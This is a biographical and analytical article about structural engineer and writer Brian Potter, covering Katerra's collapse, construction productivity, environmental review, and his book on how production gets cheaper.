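# Brian Potter: engineer, author of Construction Physics and infrastructure fellow at the Institute for Progress

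## From structural engineer to fellow at the Institute for Progress

Brian Potter is an American structural engineer who writes about why buildings and other physical things cost what they do. He began the newsletter Construction Physics in 2020 and is a senior infrastructure fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. In October 2025 Stripe Press published *The Origins of Efficiency*, his book on how products get cheaper. His subjects now include house framing, shipyards, power lines and the data centers that AI companies are building.

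People read Potter largely because he knows the building trade firsthand and researches his subjects thoroughly. He worked as a structural engineer, then managed engineers at a startup that spent billions of dollars trying to make buildings cheaper and went bankrupt. On the podcast Hyperlegible in 2025, host Packy McCormick said that Potter's newsletter had reached 600,000 words, that he thought he had read most of them, and that he had relied on them in his own research. When McCormick asked for a single theme in his writing, Potter answered that things are almost always more complicated than they seem.

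### Ten years in the building trade

Potter studied civil engineering as an undergraduate at Georgia Tech, and his master's degree, from the University of Central Florida, is in systems engineering. According to his Institute for Progress biography, he worked as a structural engineer for 15 years. Structural engineers work out what loads a building must carry and size its beams, columns and foundations to carry them. His projects included parking garages, apartment buildings and water treatment plants.

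He told Substack, which hosts his newsletter, in an early interview that he had done this work as a consulting engineer, for a subcontractor and as a design-builder. A consulting engineer designs the structure and hands over drawings for someone else to build. A subcontractor does one part of the job for the general contractor in charge of the site, and a design-builder both designs the building and puts it up. The difference matters for understanding costs, because the extra expense of an awkward detail falls on the subcontractor who has to build it and seldom on the consultant who drew it.

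He also learned his way of doing research on the job. When a firm took on a type of building he had never designed, he looked up every design guide the industry associations had published for it and based his decisions on accepted practice, because a mistake could injure people or make him lose his license. He told McCormick that he probably carried the habit over to the newsletter without noticing. He picks a topic narrow enough that he can read nearly everything on it, usually one he knows little about.

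In those years, Potter was struck by how wasteful construction was. Engineers designed each building from scratch when they could have reused an earlier design, and crews built each one by hand on its site. The usual measure of the problem is construction productivity, which is how much building the industry produces for a given amount of labor, or of labor, capital and materials together. *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter 2025) cites an estimate that output per hour worked in American construction grew by a factor of only 1.1 between 1947 and 2010, compared with 8.6 in manufacturing. An obvious remedy is to make construction more like manufacturing through prefabrication, which means making a building or large parts of it in a factory and assembling them on the site. In 2018, after ten years in the industry, Potter joined a company whose entire business depended on prefabrication.

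### Katerra

Michael Marks and Fritz Wolff founded Katerra in 2015. Marks had run Flex, a contract manufacturer that makes electronics for companies such as Microsoft and Cisco. Fortune (2017) described his plan as applying his supply-chain experience there to construction. Wolff came from the Wolff Company, an apartment developer.

On an ordinary project, the developer hires an architect, the architect brings in engineers, and a general contractor wins the job and splits it among subcontractors, who each buy their own materials. According to Construction Dive, Katerra presented itself as architect, engineer, general contractor and subcontractor all at once, and it meant to own the factories too. Marks explained in McKinsey's *Voices on Infrastructure* that Katerra's own plant would supply the walls, windows, kitchens, bathrooms and cabinets, which would raise the company's margins even on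 buildings that looked conventional from the outside.

SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, joined an $865 million funding round that valued Katerra at $3 billion, according to Bisnow's *Meet The $3B Tech Startup Shaking Up Construction And Development*. Korn Ferry's *Trouble in Katteradise* puts the total raised at $2 billion and the 2019 valuation at $4 billion, with more than 700 projects under way at one point. CREtech's *How a SoftBank-Backed Construction Startup Burned Through $3 Billion* gives a higher figure, and Potter himself has written of several billion dollars in venture capital. Some of the difference may come from debt, since Katerra borrowed money as well as selling shares.

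Potter built and managed a team of structural engineers at Katerra. He described the job to Jim O'Shaughnessy in April 2026 in *How to Fix America's Building Problem*, an episode of O'Shaughnessy's podcast Infinite Loops. At first the work was mostly preparation for growth: finding engineers and drafters, setting design standards, and getting software in place for the many projects expected. Katerra did put up buildings, but far fewer than his department had prepared for, and people around him began to ask whether they would ever really build any. Costs kept coming back too high, the factories had trouble with their processes, and the engineers kept redesigning the same products. Katerra then went through repeated rounds of layoffs and let his whole team go in one of them. He left after about two and a half years for another engineering job.

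According to GfxSpeak's *Katerra Kaput*, Katerra told employees at the start of June 2021 that it could not make payroll. It blamed Covid-19, the rising cost of labor and materials, and the collapse that March of Greensill Capital, one of its lenders. Kroll's bankruptcy record shows that the company filed for bankruptcy on June 6, 2021.

Potter's own explanation starts with Katerra expanding before it had what investors call product-market fit, meaning a product that customers plainly want to buy. That is a costly mistake for a software company, but it is much worse for one that builds factories, because a $100 million plant is far harder to change than code. His best example is cross-laminated timber, a kind of very thick plywood, perhaps nine inches deep, that can serve as floors and structural walls. Katerra bet heavily on it and built what Potter thinks was the largest such plant in the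 world. By the time the plant opened, managers had concluded that the material was too expensive for what they wanted to do, and as he understands it they were soon trying to get rid of the plant. Katerra also brought the building trades in-house, and it had grown to 10,000 people by the time it questioned whether to hire them from outside instead.

Katerra had also misjudged its customers. Architects preferred the products they knew and did not want to specify Katerra's, Potter wrote in a passage quoted in Architect Magazine's *Katerra's $2 Billion Legacy*. Bisnow reports that Katerra's principal client was the Wolff Company until it signed up three large outside developers. Because Wolff was the co-founder's own firm, its orders were weak evidence that other customers wanted the product.

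Slower growth would have made the failure less expensive, but Potter doubts that it would have produced cheap buildings, because he came to distrust the economics of prefabrication itself. He explained why in October 2022 on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Brian Potter* episode. Materials make up roughly half the construction cost of a single-family house, and a factory pays about as much for lumber and drywall as a crew on a site does. The savings therefore have to come from labor, the other half, and some of that work, such as digging the hole and laying the foundation, has to be done on site. If a factory cut the total labor on a house by 30 percent, the construction cost would fall by about 15 percent, and the builder would have to pay for the factory and the trucks out of that saving. In a 2025 paper, Potter adds two more costs, the extra structure a module needs to withstand transport and the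 connectors that join the modules on arrival. Katerra's plan needed savings large enough to pay back billions of dollars of investment, and Potter concluded that "the math just does not work out."

Some former colleagues give more weight to the pandemic, and have told Potter that without it Katerra would have muddled through as a normal, unrevolutionary business. He grants that they may be right. But the layoffs had begun before Covid, and the pandemic seems to have worsened the trouble with costs more than it caused it. Potter told O'Shaughnessy that pressure from SoftBank to grow at any price fit the pattern, but that he had no firsthand knowledge of it.

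### The newsletter

While still at Katerra, Potter learned that its central idea was old. Builders and industrialists had been trying to become the Henry Ford of housing since at least the 1930s, when mass production had made cars cheap and houses looked like the natural next step. He asked what was different this time and, as he told McCormick, never got a good answer. He began reading the history of building technology to find one, and that reading led to Construction Physics. He has said the episode left him astonished at how little people understood about what would make construction work better. Still, he told O'Shaughnessy that he was glad to live in a country where investors would risk so much on a speculative idea, even if this one was badly thought through.

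Potter was more hopeful in the first years than later. In the Substack interview he said that most of the "obvious" improvements to construction don't necessarily work any better, but he also thought the industry was in the early stages of big, visible changes. He thought self-driving and electric trucks might make it cheaper to move large building parts, and robots, sensors and drones might make the building site more like a factory. By 2026 he was describing the main theme of his work on construction as the absence of easy solutions.

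For a long time Potter held himself to an essay a week and split longer pieces into parts, including a four-part history of the electric grid. He still had a day job. *Deconstructing Katerra*, a podcast from the Australian building-industry research center Building 4.0 CRC, lists him as structural department manager at the engineering firm DEVITA, on a panel with a professor of project management and an executive from the developer Lendlease. His early readers included architects and builders, as might be expected, and, more surprisingly, people in software. One of them, Ben Kuhn, commented on an essay that many of the causes Potter gave for stagnation in construction, such as sequential tasks and unpredictable delivery times, are just as common in software. When the host Dwarkesh Patel raised this with him, Potter agreed, but said that a finished program can go to a million users, which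 pays for a lot of overruns, while a construction project produces only one building.

Potter's first outside money came in December 2021 from Emergent Ventures, a small-grants program that the economist Tyler Cowen runs at George Mason University. Cowen announced the grant on his blog, in Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, seventeenth cohort* (2021), giving its purpose as improving productivity in construction "through both writing and practice." Construction Physics was already more than a year old, and Cowen's announcement links to it, so an unofficial directory of the grants, Emergent Atlas' *Brian Potter*, is wrong that the grant "became" the newsletter. Patel recalled Cowen saying that the world needed more blogs devoted to a single area, and considered Potter's a model of one.

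### The Institute for Progress

Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp were at the top of the same list of winners. Cowen was funding them to start a think tank "related to progress studies," a loose movement of writers and researchers who ask what makes societies richer and more capable, and how to encourage it. A month later, on January 20, 2022, *Progress is a policy choice* (Stapp and Watney, 2022) announced the think tank's opening as the Institute for Progress and gave its mission as speeding up scientific, technological and industrial progress "while safeguarding humanity's future." By May 2026 it had a staff of 35.

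Potter was working with the institute by September 13, 2022, when it published his report on environmental review. Federal law requires this study of a project's environmental effects before a federal agency acts on the project. That October, he told Patel that he was "a little bit out of the engineering game." He said that when he managed young engineers, he was always on the verge of telling them to learn to code and earn three or four times as much.

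As a fellow, Potter publishes Construction Physics and works on infrastructure policy, which he summed up in an essay there as deciding what the country should build and how to make it easier to build. The reports on his institute page include two on transmission lines and others on the cost of nuclear plants, the technology behind the shale gas boom and long-duration energy storage. Housing is nearly absent from the list, although he started with buildings. The reason he gave O'Shaughnessy is that city councils and local review boards decide most of what happens to housing, and the federal government can do little more than coax them. It has real power over pipelines, transmission lines and large solar plants, so a change in federal permitting rules could have a large effect.

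The Institute for Progress treats *Construction Physics* as part of its output. It lists the newsletter first among the five on its *Projects* page, where it says it supports them to provide "a public platform for deep research and ideation," and it summarizes Potter's new essays in its monthly bulletin. The arrangement suits a writer who spends a week on a 3,000-word essay and about two weeks on a 9,000-word one. In mid-2026, the directory Reletter listed the newsletter as having 322 issues and thousands of paid subscribers.

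Potter works from home, outside Atlanta. He writes in the morning, for the three or four hours he can do it well, and spends the afternoon reading, analyzing data and, increasingly, asking AI models to find sources or write a script. Some of his best subjects have come from other people. He thinks these include the subject of his most popular essay, a history of how American factories built aircraft in the Second World War.

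That essay has nothing to do with buildings, and he has now written many like it. He told the unSILOed Podcast, in *The Race to Efficiency & Why Construction Is Behind*, that to find out why construction wasn't getting more efficient, he first had to learn what had worked in other industries. That reading led to the book. He used to keep a guide to his essays on the site, arranged by topic, but he took it down once the topics had become too varied for it to be useful.

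## Construction Physics on why buildings do not get cheaper

In a series of essays in the first half of 2026, Potter returned to the question that had started his newsletter, why buildings do not get cheaper. He argues that construction productivity has barely improved in decades, that building costs rise as fast as inflation or faster, and that moving the work into factories has helped much less than people hoped. He attributes much of this to the nature of buildings themselves. Some economists attribute more of it to land-use rules, and the difference matters because legislatures can change those rules.

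### Productivity and costs

Economists usually measure construction productivity by taking what customers spent on building, adjusting for rising prices, and dividing by the hours worked. In *Where Are the Economies of Scale in Homebuilding?*, Potter (2026) reports that the productivity gap between construction and manufacturing in the United States also appears in almost every country he has looked at. Goldman Sachs' *Why has productivity in the US construction industry stagnated?*, which Potter has discussed, estimates that American construction productivity has fallen 0.6 percent a year since 1965, while productivity in the wider economy has risen about 1.6 percent a year. Over sixty years, the output of an hour of construction work has fallen by about 30 percent, while the output of an hour of work in the economy as a whole has grown to about two and a half times what it was. Elsie Peng,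 the bank's economist, finds that construction productivity has declined across advanced economies, most severely in the United States, so a cause peculiar to the United States can explain only part of the decline.

The weak point in such figures is the adjustment for inflation. Suppose a new house costs twice what one cost twenty years ago. Part of the increase is inflation, and part pays for better insulation, wiring and bathrooms. If statisticians count the whole increase as inflation, builders look less productive than they are. According to Conversable Economist's *Why Is Productivity Falling in the US Construction Sector?* (2025), researchers who checked the measurements with other methods still found productivity falling.

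Counting houses instead of dollars avoids the price index. In *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) found that the number of homes built per construction worker stagnated from 1900 to 1940, rose sharply after the Second World War and fell sharply after 1970. Their count ignores quality, treating a large modern house and a small postwar one as equal, so it can't settle the question. But it does show that the price index alone doesn't explain the decline.

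In most industries, more productive companies take business from less productive ones, which raises average productivity. In *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found no sign of this among American states. States with more productive builders did not gain a larger share of the country's construction, and if anything their share fell. An error in a national price index would shift every state's productivity figure together, so it could hardly produce that pattern. They also found that builders had become less efficient at turning materials into buildings.

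When construction productivity stagnates, the cost of an unchanged building goes up because builders have to pay enough to keep workers from leaving for industries where productivity and pay are rising. To measure the increase, Potter assembled cost indexes going back to 1870, which track the price of a standard building or of a standard bundle of labor and materials. The Institute for Progress' *IFP Update* (2026) reports that over that whole period, and around the world, construction costs tended to rise at or above the rate of inflation. Indexes that price a fixed bundle are weaker evidence than those that price a whole building, because they would miss any saving from using less labor.

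The blogger Brandon Donnelly reproduced an earlier version of this exercise by Potter. Most of the indexes had risen faster than consumer inflation, but the prices of building materials alone usually had not. Donnelly (2023), in *Construction usually doesn't get cheaper*, concluded that labor was the likely cause, which fits the productivity figures.

Building costs are only part of what a home buyer pays, though. In 2025 Potter and Syverson published a paper comparing construction costs with house prices. Chicago Booth, the business school where Syverson teaches, reports that costs rose faster than prices early in the postwar period, but that prices began rising faster in the late 1970s. Since 1975, house prices have outpaced building costs by at least 60 percent. The gap was widest in northeastern cities in the early 1980s and in California by the early 2000s. Cheaper construction would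 help buyers in such places, but much of what they pay is for land and the right to build on it.

### Why factories have not helped

Potter looked at Sweden to test some enthusiasts' claim that prefabrication would cut costs if builders used it widely. He told O'Shaughnessy that factories there produce something like 80 or 90 percent of single-family houses and 40 percent of apartment buildings. From what he can see, Swedish homes still cost more than American ones. Wages and building standards differ between the two countries, so the comparison can't prove that factories save nothing, but Swedish builders have not cut the cost of houses the way Ford cut the cost of cars.

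Another common explanation is that buildings vary too much. Spoken Goods' *Why It's Still So Expensive to Build Homes in America*, a summary of an interview with Potter, mentions roughly 20,000 American jurisdictions that issue building permits under slightly different codes. Soil, wind and earthquake risk also change from site to site. A factory that has to alter its product for each town and lot loses the repetition that keeps production costs low. TBPN Digest's *Why construction productivity keeps falling* (2025), which summarizes another interview, traces Katerra's failure to the same problem.

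In his May 2026 essay on economies of scale, the savings per unit that come from making more units, Potter tests an explanation like this by looking for a case in which the supposed obstacle is missing and checking whether costs behave differently. He chose manufactured homes, once called mobile homes, which workers build in a factory on a steel chassis and trucks carry to the site. One federal code covers the whole country, and factory work is disrupted less often than ordinary building by changes of site and crew. American companies make about 100,000 of these homes a year.

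Potter used the annual reports of four manufacturers to compare their gross margins, the share of the sale price left after the cost of producing the home.

| Manufacturer | Homes a year | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nobility Homes | 391 | 32% |
| Legacy Housing | 1,703 | 28% |
| Cavco | about 20,000 | 23% |
| Champion | about 26,000 | 27% |

If size made homes much cheaper to produce, the two big companies should have higher margins, unless they were passing the savings on to buyers. Potter allows for that possibility in conventional homebuilding, where the large builder Lennar has said it keeps prices low to hold its market share.

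The size of the factories is better evidence. A typical plant at any of the four companies employs 100 to 300 people and builds several hundred homes a year, so Champion and Cavco each need several dozen plants. A modern car factory makes several hundred thousand cars a year. The housing plants also have little machinery. At Nobility, Legacy and Cavco, the equipment is worth a third to a half as much as the buildings, while Ford's equipment and tooling are worth more than three times as much as its buildings.

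Transport explains some of this. A house is bulky for its price, and Nobility and Cavco both say they can ship economically for only about 350 miles. But Potter points out that trucking costs just a few dollars a mile, so a giant factory with much lower costs could afford to ship farther. Companies also keep plants well within shipping range of each other. Cavco has three around Phoenix and two in Georgia less than 75 miles apart, and it would presumably merge each group if one big plant were much cheaper to run.

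If size helps as little as Potter suggests, it is hard to see why just three companies, Clayton Homes, Champion and Cavco, make about 90 percent of American manufactured homes. They may have advantages in buying, lending or selling, but Potter doesn't show that they do. Clayton has also announced a renovation that will let one of its plants make 3,000 homes a year.

Potter's explanation for the small factories is that building a house doesn't involve enough processing for scale to save much. He divides the cost of a finished product by the cost of what went into it. For gasoline the ratio is 1.2 to 1.3, because a refinery spreads its enormous cost over a huge output. It averages about 1.8 for parts of BMW's i3 electric car, whose production the consultancy Munro & Associates costed step by step. For an American house, with materials at about half the construction cost, it is about 2. BMW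 needed mass production to get its ratio that low, but homebuilders get close with hand tools because turning lumber and drywall into a house takes comparatively little work. Katerra's executives used to complain that "Bubba and his truck" was hard to compete with.

Suppose a house has $100,000 of materials and costs $200,000 to build. At BMW's ratio of total cost to material cost, it would cost $180,000, or 10 percent less. It would need something like a refinery's ratio to cost $125,000. Potter notes that the comparison is rough because some of his examples count purchased components as inputs, and the price of those components includes another company's labor. If he had started from steel and copper, the car's ratio would have been higher. He thinks anyone who wants large savings should look instead at cheaper materials, or at kinds of construction with a much higher ratio, such as nuclear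 plants.

### Land-use rules and the size of builders

D'Amico and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that the postwar boom shows nothing inherent to construction prevents technological progress. In their model, local land-use controls keep projects small, which keeps companies small. Small companies lack the scale to cut costs and the incentive to invest in better methods.

Potter's essay has considerable evidence that larger companies don't build much more cheaply. Lennar built over 80,000 homes in 2025 and United Homes Group sold 1,192, yet their gross margins and average prices were similar. The biggest builders subcontract virtually all their construction to local contractors. They get discounts on materials, but these are modest. CBUSA, a purchasing group that promises small builders the buying power of a top-ten national firm, saves them about $9,500 a house, which is 6 percent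 of the cost of materials, or about 3 percent of the cost of building.

However, a company can build 80,000 homes across many separate sites, and land-use rules limit the size of each project. To see whether larger projects cut costs, Potter looked at the years when builders covered whole tracts at once. Levitt and Sons built thousands of houses in the Levittowns by sending crews from house to house, each repeating its own tasks, but the houses don't appear to have cost much less than those of far smaller builders. Potter also checked old editions of the *National Construction Estimator*, a guide to building costs. They listed discounts of 10 to 20 percent for tract work on only a handful of tasks, though some editions showed large labor savings for carpentry.

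His best evidence comes from Ned Eichler, a homebuilder who wrote a history of the industry. Eichler found that firms building several hundred homes a year had a substantial cost advantage over very small ones, but that growing further added little to it. He dated most of the postwar improvements to the late 1940s and 1950s, when builders of 100 or more homes a year took over the market. This timing matches the boom that D'Amico and colleagues found. Rules that broke up the large tracts could have undone some of the gain.

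Even so, Potter's evidence suggests that bigger projects would lower costs once, rather than year after year as in manufacturing. The model's account of innovation is harder to judge from his figures, because every builder he compares uses the industry's existing methods. But Lennar and D.R. Horton, which sold over 84,000 homes in 2025, are large enough to profit from a better method, and they still build much as small firms do.

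### Environmental review

Potter told O'Shaughnessy that regulation was certainly a big part of why Americans find it hard to build, alongside the technical difficulty of improving buildings. His most detailed work on regulation concerns the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which affects power lines and highways far more than ordinary houses.

His 2022 paper for the Institute for Progress, *How to Stop Environmental Review from Harming the Environment*, starts from the fact that NEPA governs only procedure. One official said "you can pave paradise with a NEPA document," since an agency has to document the environmental effects of its plans but doesn't have to choose a less harmful one.

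Most reviews are fairly light. An agency can use a categorical exclusion for a type of action it has found harmless, such as buying a snow blower. Agencies do this perhaps 35,000 to 45,000 times a year. When an agency is unsure, it writes an environmental assessment. Only about 100 reviews a year produce an environmental impact statement, but these cover the projects with the largest effects. At the time of the paper, these reviews took 4.5 years on average.

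The paper treats uncertainty as a greater burden than time or money. Opponents can sue an agency over an inadequate review, and a long enough delay can make a project not worth building. Agencies protect themselves by including anything a judge might ask about. Under federal regulations, most impact statements should be under 150 pages, but by 2018 the average was 661. Forest Policy Pub's *Brian Potter's "How NEPA Works"* (2022) reprints a story about a Forest Service team from a longer essay of his. The regional office told the team not to use a certain watershed model, then told it to run models because a court had upheld a review that included one. After the document went out, a higher court ruled the other way and the office had second thoughts.

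Delay can also harm the environment. In 1999, a review held up a planned burn in Six Rivers National Forest, and the wildfire that the burn was meant to prevent broke out before it could take place. Reviews also delay clean energy projects. Of the Energy Department's active reviews, 42 percent concerned clean energy, transmission or conservation, and 15 percent concerned fossil fuels. The paper therefore proposes giving geothermal exploration the same exclusion that oil and gas already had, and letting a federal agency approve power lines as it approves gas pipelines. It also recommends that Congress fund "energy security corridors" with lighter review and require every agency to publish data on its reviews.

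The paper's boldest proposal is to limit judges' power to halt a project more than two years after its review began. It rejects a simple deadline for reviews because a rushed review is easier to challenge. Full impact statements took 4.5 years on average, so the two years would often have passed before the agency finished writing, and opponents of many of the largest projects would have lost their main way to stop them before knowing what the review contained.

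The paper was meant to influence a permitting deal that Senator Joe Manchin had obtained in exchange for his vote on the Inflation Reduction Act. Two weeks after it came out, Reason (2022) reported that Manchin had withdrawn the permitting language from a spending bill. Some of the paper's ideas have since made progress. In April 2026 Potter said that the government had recently changed, or was changing, the rules for geothermal drilling to bring them closer to those for oil and gas.

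Defenders of environmental review think its critics blame the law for delays with other causes. In *Choosing between Environmental Standards and a Rapid Transition to Renewable Energy*, Pleune (2023) separates productive from unproductive delay and wants reforms to target the unproductive kind. Federal courts disagreed about whether the government needed a NEPA review before designating critical habitat for an endangered species, so some designations had one and others did not. *Do we have to choose between speedy development and the environment?* (University of Utah College of Law, 2022) describes a study by Pleune's colleagues of over 643 designations, which found that the reviewed ones went through faster on average. This is good evidence that review need not slow an agency down, but designating habitat is much simpler than building a transmission line.

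NRDC's *Renewable Energy and Environmental Protection Is Not an Either/Or* objects that critics rely on stories about single projects, and that large projects attract opposition under any law. In 2023, two of Potter's colleagues, Mackenzie and Ruiz, answered NEPA's defenders in *No, NEPA really is a problem*. They pointed out that the country was set to invest at least $540 billion in clean energy over a decade, much of it in major projects that would need full reviews.

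Potter concedes in the paper that nobody has good figures on the law's benefits. His case is strongest on defensive paperwork, where agency staff themselves describe the waste, though a commenter at Forest Policy Pub replied that an agency need only give a meaningful answer to the issues people raise. He overreaches when he calls the many federal, state and local vetoes over infrastructure "likely the primary cause" of high American building costs. His later work gives much more weight to the building process itself.

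### Neighbors and growth

Most housing decisions are local, and Potter thinks residents often have sensible reasons to oppose new housing. A new apartment building lowers rents slightly across a city, but the noise and traffic fall on the people next door. Those neighbors have a strong reason to object, while hardly anyone gains enough to turn up in support. Potter calls this concentrated harms and diffuse benefits. He saw it near his own home, when a developer proposed a retirement community and many neighbors opposed it.

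People have always disliked construction next door, so that dislike alone can't explain why opposition grew so much stronger after the 1960s. Potter uses the example of California, which had once been proud of its growth and had put up a sign comparing its population with New York's. Isegoria's *Residents found themselves surrounded by polluted water, poisoned air* (2024) quotes his essay on what changed. Growth had brought pollution, crowded schools and overloaded sewers. Largely white neighborhoods of single-family houses also faced new apartment buildings for poor and minority tenants. Californians responded by restricting land use.

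He also credits Marc Dunkelman's book *Why Nothing Works*, which describes a national turn against government power at about the same time. New laws, including NEPA, gave citizens ways to stop public projects in court. Potter thinks many of these laws were good as first conceived, but that together they have left agencies barely able to act.

He would like states to loosen the limits towns put on growth, and he attributes much of Austin's recent expansion to how easy it is to build housing there. When O'Shaughnessy asked whether local obstruction was permanent, Potter said he wished he knew an easy answer, and that he could suggest little beyond a slow change in how people think about growth.

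## The Origins of Efficiency and its account of falling costs

*The Origins of Efficiency* grew out of Potter's reading on how other industries had cut their costs while construction had not, and most of the book is about those industries. Its subject is production efficiency, which means making a product with less time, labor, material or other resources. The economist Arnold Kling observed in a review for Econlib that economists usually look at such gains in the aggregate and call them "technological change." Potter instead asks what people in the factory did to bring the cost down.

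The introduction to *The Origins of Efficiency* treats penicillin as a production problem rather than just a discovery. The original mold made so little of the drug that researchers used up a year's supply in their first trial, and the police officer they were treating relapsed and died. Scientists then searched tens of thousands of strains and found a better one on a moldy cantaloupe. It grew submerged in tanks holding thousands of gallons, and mutants bred from it, some with X-rays, yielded up to 100 times as much penicillin as Alexander Fleming's mold. Monthly production rose from 80 million units in 1943 to over 18 billion in early 1944. The cost of a vial fell from $200 in 1943 to $1.30 in 1952.

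### How a process gets cheaper

Potter defines a production process as a series of steps that gradually turn input materials into a finished product. *The Long March of Process*, a review in American Affairs, quotes this definition and lists five elements that Potter finds in every process: the method, the rate of production, the cost of what goes in and comes out, the buffer, and the variability of the output. The buffer is the stock of materials and half-finished goods waiting for the next step, such as the loaves waiting to go into the oven in Kling's example of a bakery. Producers can cut costs by improving any of these elements or by removing a step.

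The penicillin makers changed the method. Potter thinks new methods tend to follow an S-curve, in which they start out worse than the old way, improve quickly once engineers settle on a good design, and level off when few improvements are left. In his earlier newsletter essay *Where are my damn learning curves?*, he gives the example of piston-engined aircraft, whose speed rose from 30 miles an hour in 1903 to over 500 in 1944 and has hardly risen since. Faster aircraft needed a different kind of engine. Similarly, chipmakers have had to change their lithography, the technique for printing circuits on silicon, to keep making the features smaller.

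The Ford Model T is a good example of most of the other changes. *How Ford built “an efficiency engine” around the Model T* (Potter 2025), an excerpt from the book, describes how Ford reduced the cost of inputs by stamping parts out of steel when other carmakers cast them. The stamped crankcase took 11 months to develop. Ford also began shipping cars in pieces to local assembly plants, because a freight car could hold the parts of 26 Model Ts but only three or four finished ones.

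Removing a production step saves everything the step used and prevents any errors it might have caused. Ford saved only a tiny amount per car by eliminating a pair of forged brackets from the chassis. But across the 200,000 cars Ford built in 1914, fitting the brackets would have required 1.2 million screws and, if it took one minute per car, over 3,300 hours of work.

The same arithmetic explains much of the advantage of scale. A large producer spreads its fixed costs over more units, and some equipment yields proportionally more output as it gets bigger. Potter also calls scale a "gating mechanism," since many other improvements have high fixed costs that only a large producer can afford. Ford, for example, could buy a machine that did nothing but paint wheels. It could also absorb the cost of failures. In 1916 it threw out a custom piston-making machine that had cost $180,000, about $5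 million in 2023 dollars, and went back to simple lathes. But growth also adds costs, such as the extra managers a big company needs to pass information between its parts.

Variability is harder to see. Potter imagines a pin factory in which every step takes exactly 10 seconds but fails 1 percent of the time. Each failure wastes a pin and leaves the next machine idle. With ten such steps, the factory would lose almost 10 percent of its pins. Managers can hold extra stock to keep the machines busy, but they have to pay for it. It is cheaper in the long run to find the cause of the failures, which may be one bad machine setting or many small disturbances, or to redesign the product so that small errors don't matter. Ford controlled deliveries carefully and timed its assembly lines precisely, so it was able to keep only six to ten days' worth of parts on hand.

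The largest savings came when several changes reinforced one another. Interchangeable parts made the moving assembly line possible. Ford began installing the line in 1913, and by April 1914 it had cut the time to assemble a car from 12.5 hours to 93 minutes. Lower costs let Ford cut prices, which brought in more buyers, whose orders paid for more machines. The price of the car fell from $850 in 1908 to $360 in 1916.

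### The learning curve

Cost often falls in a surprisingly regular way as this goes on. The learning curve is the pattern in which the cost of a unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total output to date doubles. In *Where are my damn learning curves?*, Potter traces it to a 1936 article by Theodore Wright, who found that the labor needed to build an airplane fell 20 percent with each doubling. If b is the fraction of the cost that remains after one doubling, the cost of unit number x is

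C(x) = C(1) × b^(log₂ x)

where log₂ x is the number of doublings so far. As an illustration, suppose the first machine of some kind costs $1,000 and b is 0.8. The second machine costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512. After ten doublings the 1,024th costs $107, or about 11 percent of the first, because 0.8 to the tenth power is 0.107. The first 20 percent saving took one more machine, and the next one will take another 1,024. A young industry can therefore cut costs quickly while an old one, on the same curve, barely seems to improve.

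Potter reports that unit costs usually fall by 10 to 40 percent each time cumulative production doubles. The rate varies widely, even between plants in the same industry, and is hard to predict. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, calls the curve just the line that fits the data points, and notes that costs can level off or rise, as when a contract is ending and workers move to other production lines.

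A close fit to Wright's curve does not show that output caused the fall in cost. At Ford, price cuts raised sales, so some of the causation ran the other way. New technology from outside an industry can also produce a close fit. Suppose an industry's total output doubles every three years, and better machines from its suppliers cut its costs by 20 percent every three years. Its figures would fit the curve perfectly even if its own workers had learned nothing. Potter acknowledges in his essay that the curve combines the effects of new technology, economies of scale and practice. He also warns that learning curves "don't 'just happen'", because somebody has to look for the improvements.

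The evidence for learning is better where the equipment stayed the same. The Horndal iron works in Sweden raised output per hour of labor by 2 percent a year for 15 years without new investment, a total gain of about 35 percent. Potter also retells Hirschmann's story of a wrench factory where a new worker was tinkering with the furnace temperature and spoiling the forgings. An investigator worked out that hotter metal shrank more as it cooled, so gradually raising the temperature could make up for wear on the die. Each die then lasted for three times as many wrenches.

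Interruptions can also reverse gains in efficiency. A maker of television tubes improved steadily during a 16-week run, then switched to short runs every eight weeks and lost much of the gain. On one concrete building, productivity dropped after a week's Easter holiday. The technology had not changed, so the crew had probably lost its rhythm, though any restart takes some time. Potter told the unSILOed Podcast that much of what a factory can do depends on things nobody has written down, which are in its workers' heads or in the way its processes fit together. That makes it hard to move to a new place.

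### Where costs have not fallen

In his learning-curve essay, Potter called the missing curve "by far the most irritating" of the deficiencies he had found in construction. The United States had about 45 million homes in 1950 and has built over 100 million since, which is about 1.7 doublings. At savings of 10 to 15 percent per doubling, homes should have become 17 to 25 percent cheaper. That would have been modest progress for seven decades, but building costs have risen as fast as inflation or faster.

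Potter argues that builders do learn, but keep having to start over because each new project brings a new crew, site and design. A 1965 United Nations report gathered studies of repetitive building work in a dozen countries, and in most cases later floors and later copies of a building went up faster. Builders also gain less from scale than power companies do. Potter wrote that doubling the inputs to a power plant more than doubles its output, while doubling the size of a building "just gets you twice as much building." One reader replied that the returns can be even worse, because going from three stories to six may require elevators and a stiffer frame.

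Potter gives housing particular attention in the book's chapter on failures to improve. According to the American Affairs review, he says that outdoor work is hard to mechanize and that a boom-and-bust market makes it risky to expand. He also cites Baumol's cost disease, in which rising pay in more productive industries pushes up builders' wages too.

The publisher's description, reproduced by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, names medicine and education alongside housing as fields where much work remains. Potter's conditions fit parts of medicine and education. The price of penicillin fell by a factor of 1,000 after inflation between 1945 and 1982, because a factory can make the same dose over and over. A doctor's appointment is different every time, and much of its cost is the doctor's time. A school could spread a teacher's salary over more pupils, but most parents would consider the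 bigger class worse. Baumol's effect then raises the cost of both appointments and teaching. This only partly explains hospital and school costs, since it leaves out insurance, regulation and how governments pay for these services.

It is easy to find missing conditions after costs have failed to fall, so testing the theory requires cases that could have contradicted it. Food processors are one such case. Their vegetables vary by region and season, which should disrupt learning, and a study Potter cites found no learning curve among them. TBPN Digest reports that he applied the same reasoning to energy in a 2025 interview. Solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper because factories make them in huge numbers with little customization, while builders put up few nuclear reactors and engineer each one heavily for its site. This comparison is weaker because Potter's own essay shows American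 nuclear plants on a learning curve until the early 1970s, even though they were custom projects then too, so something else must have changed.

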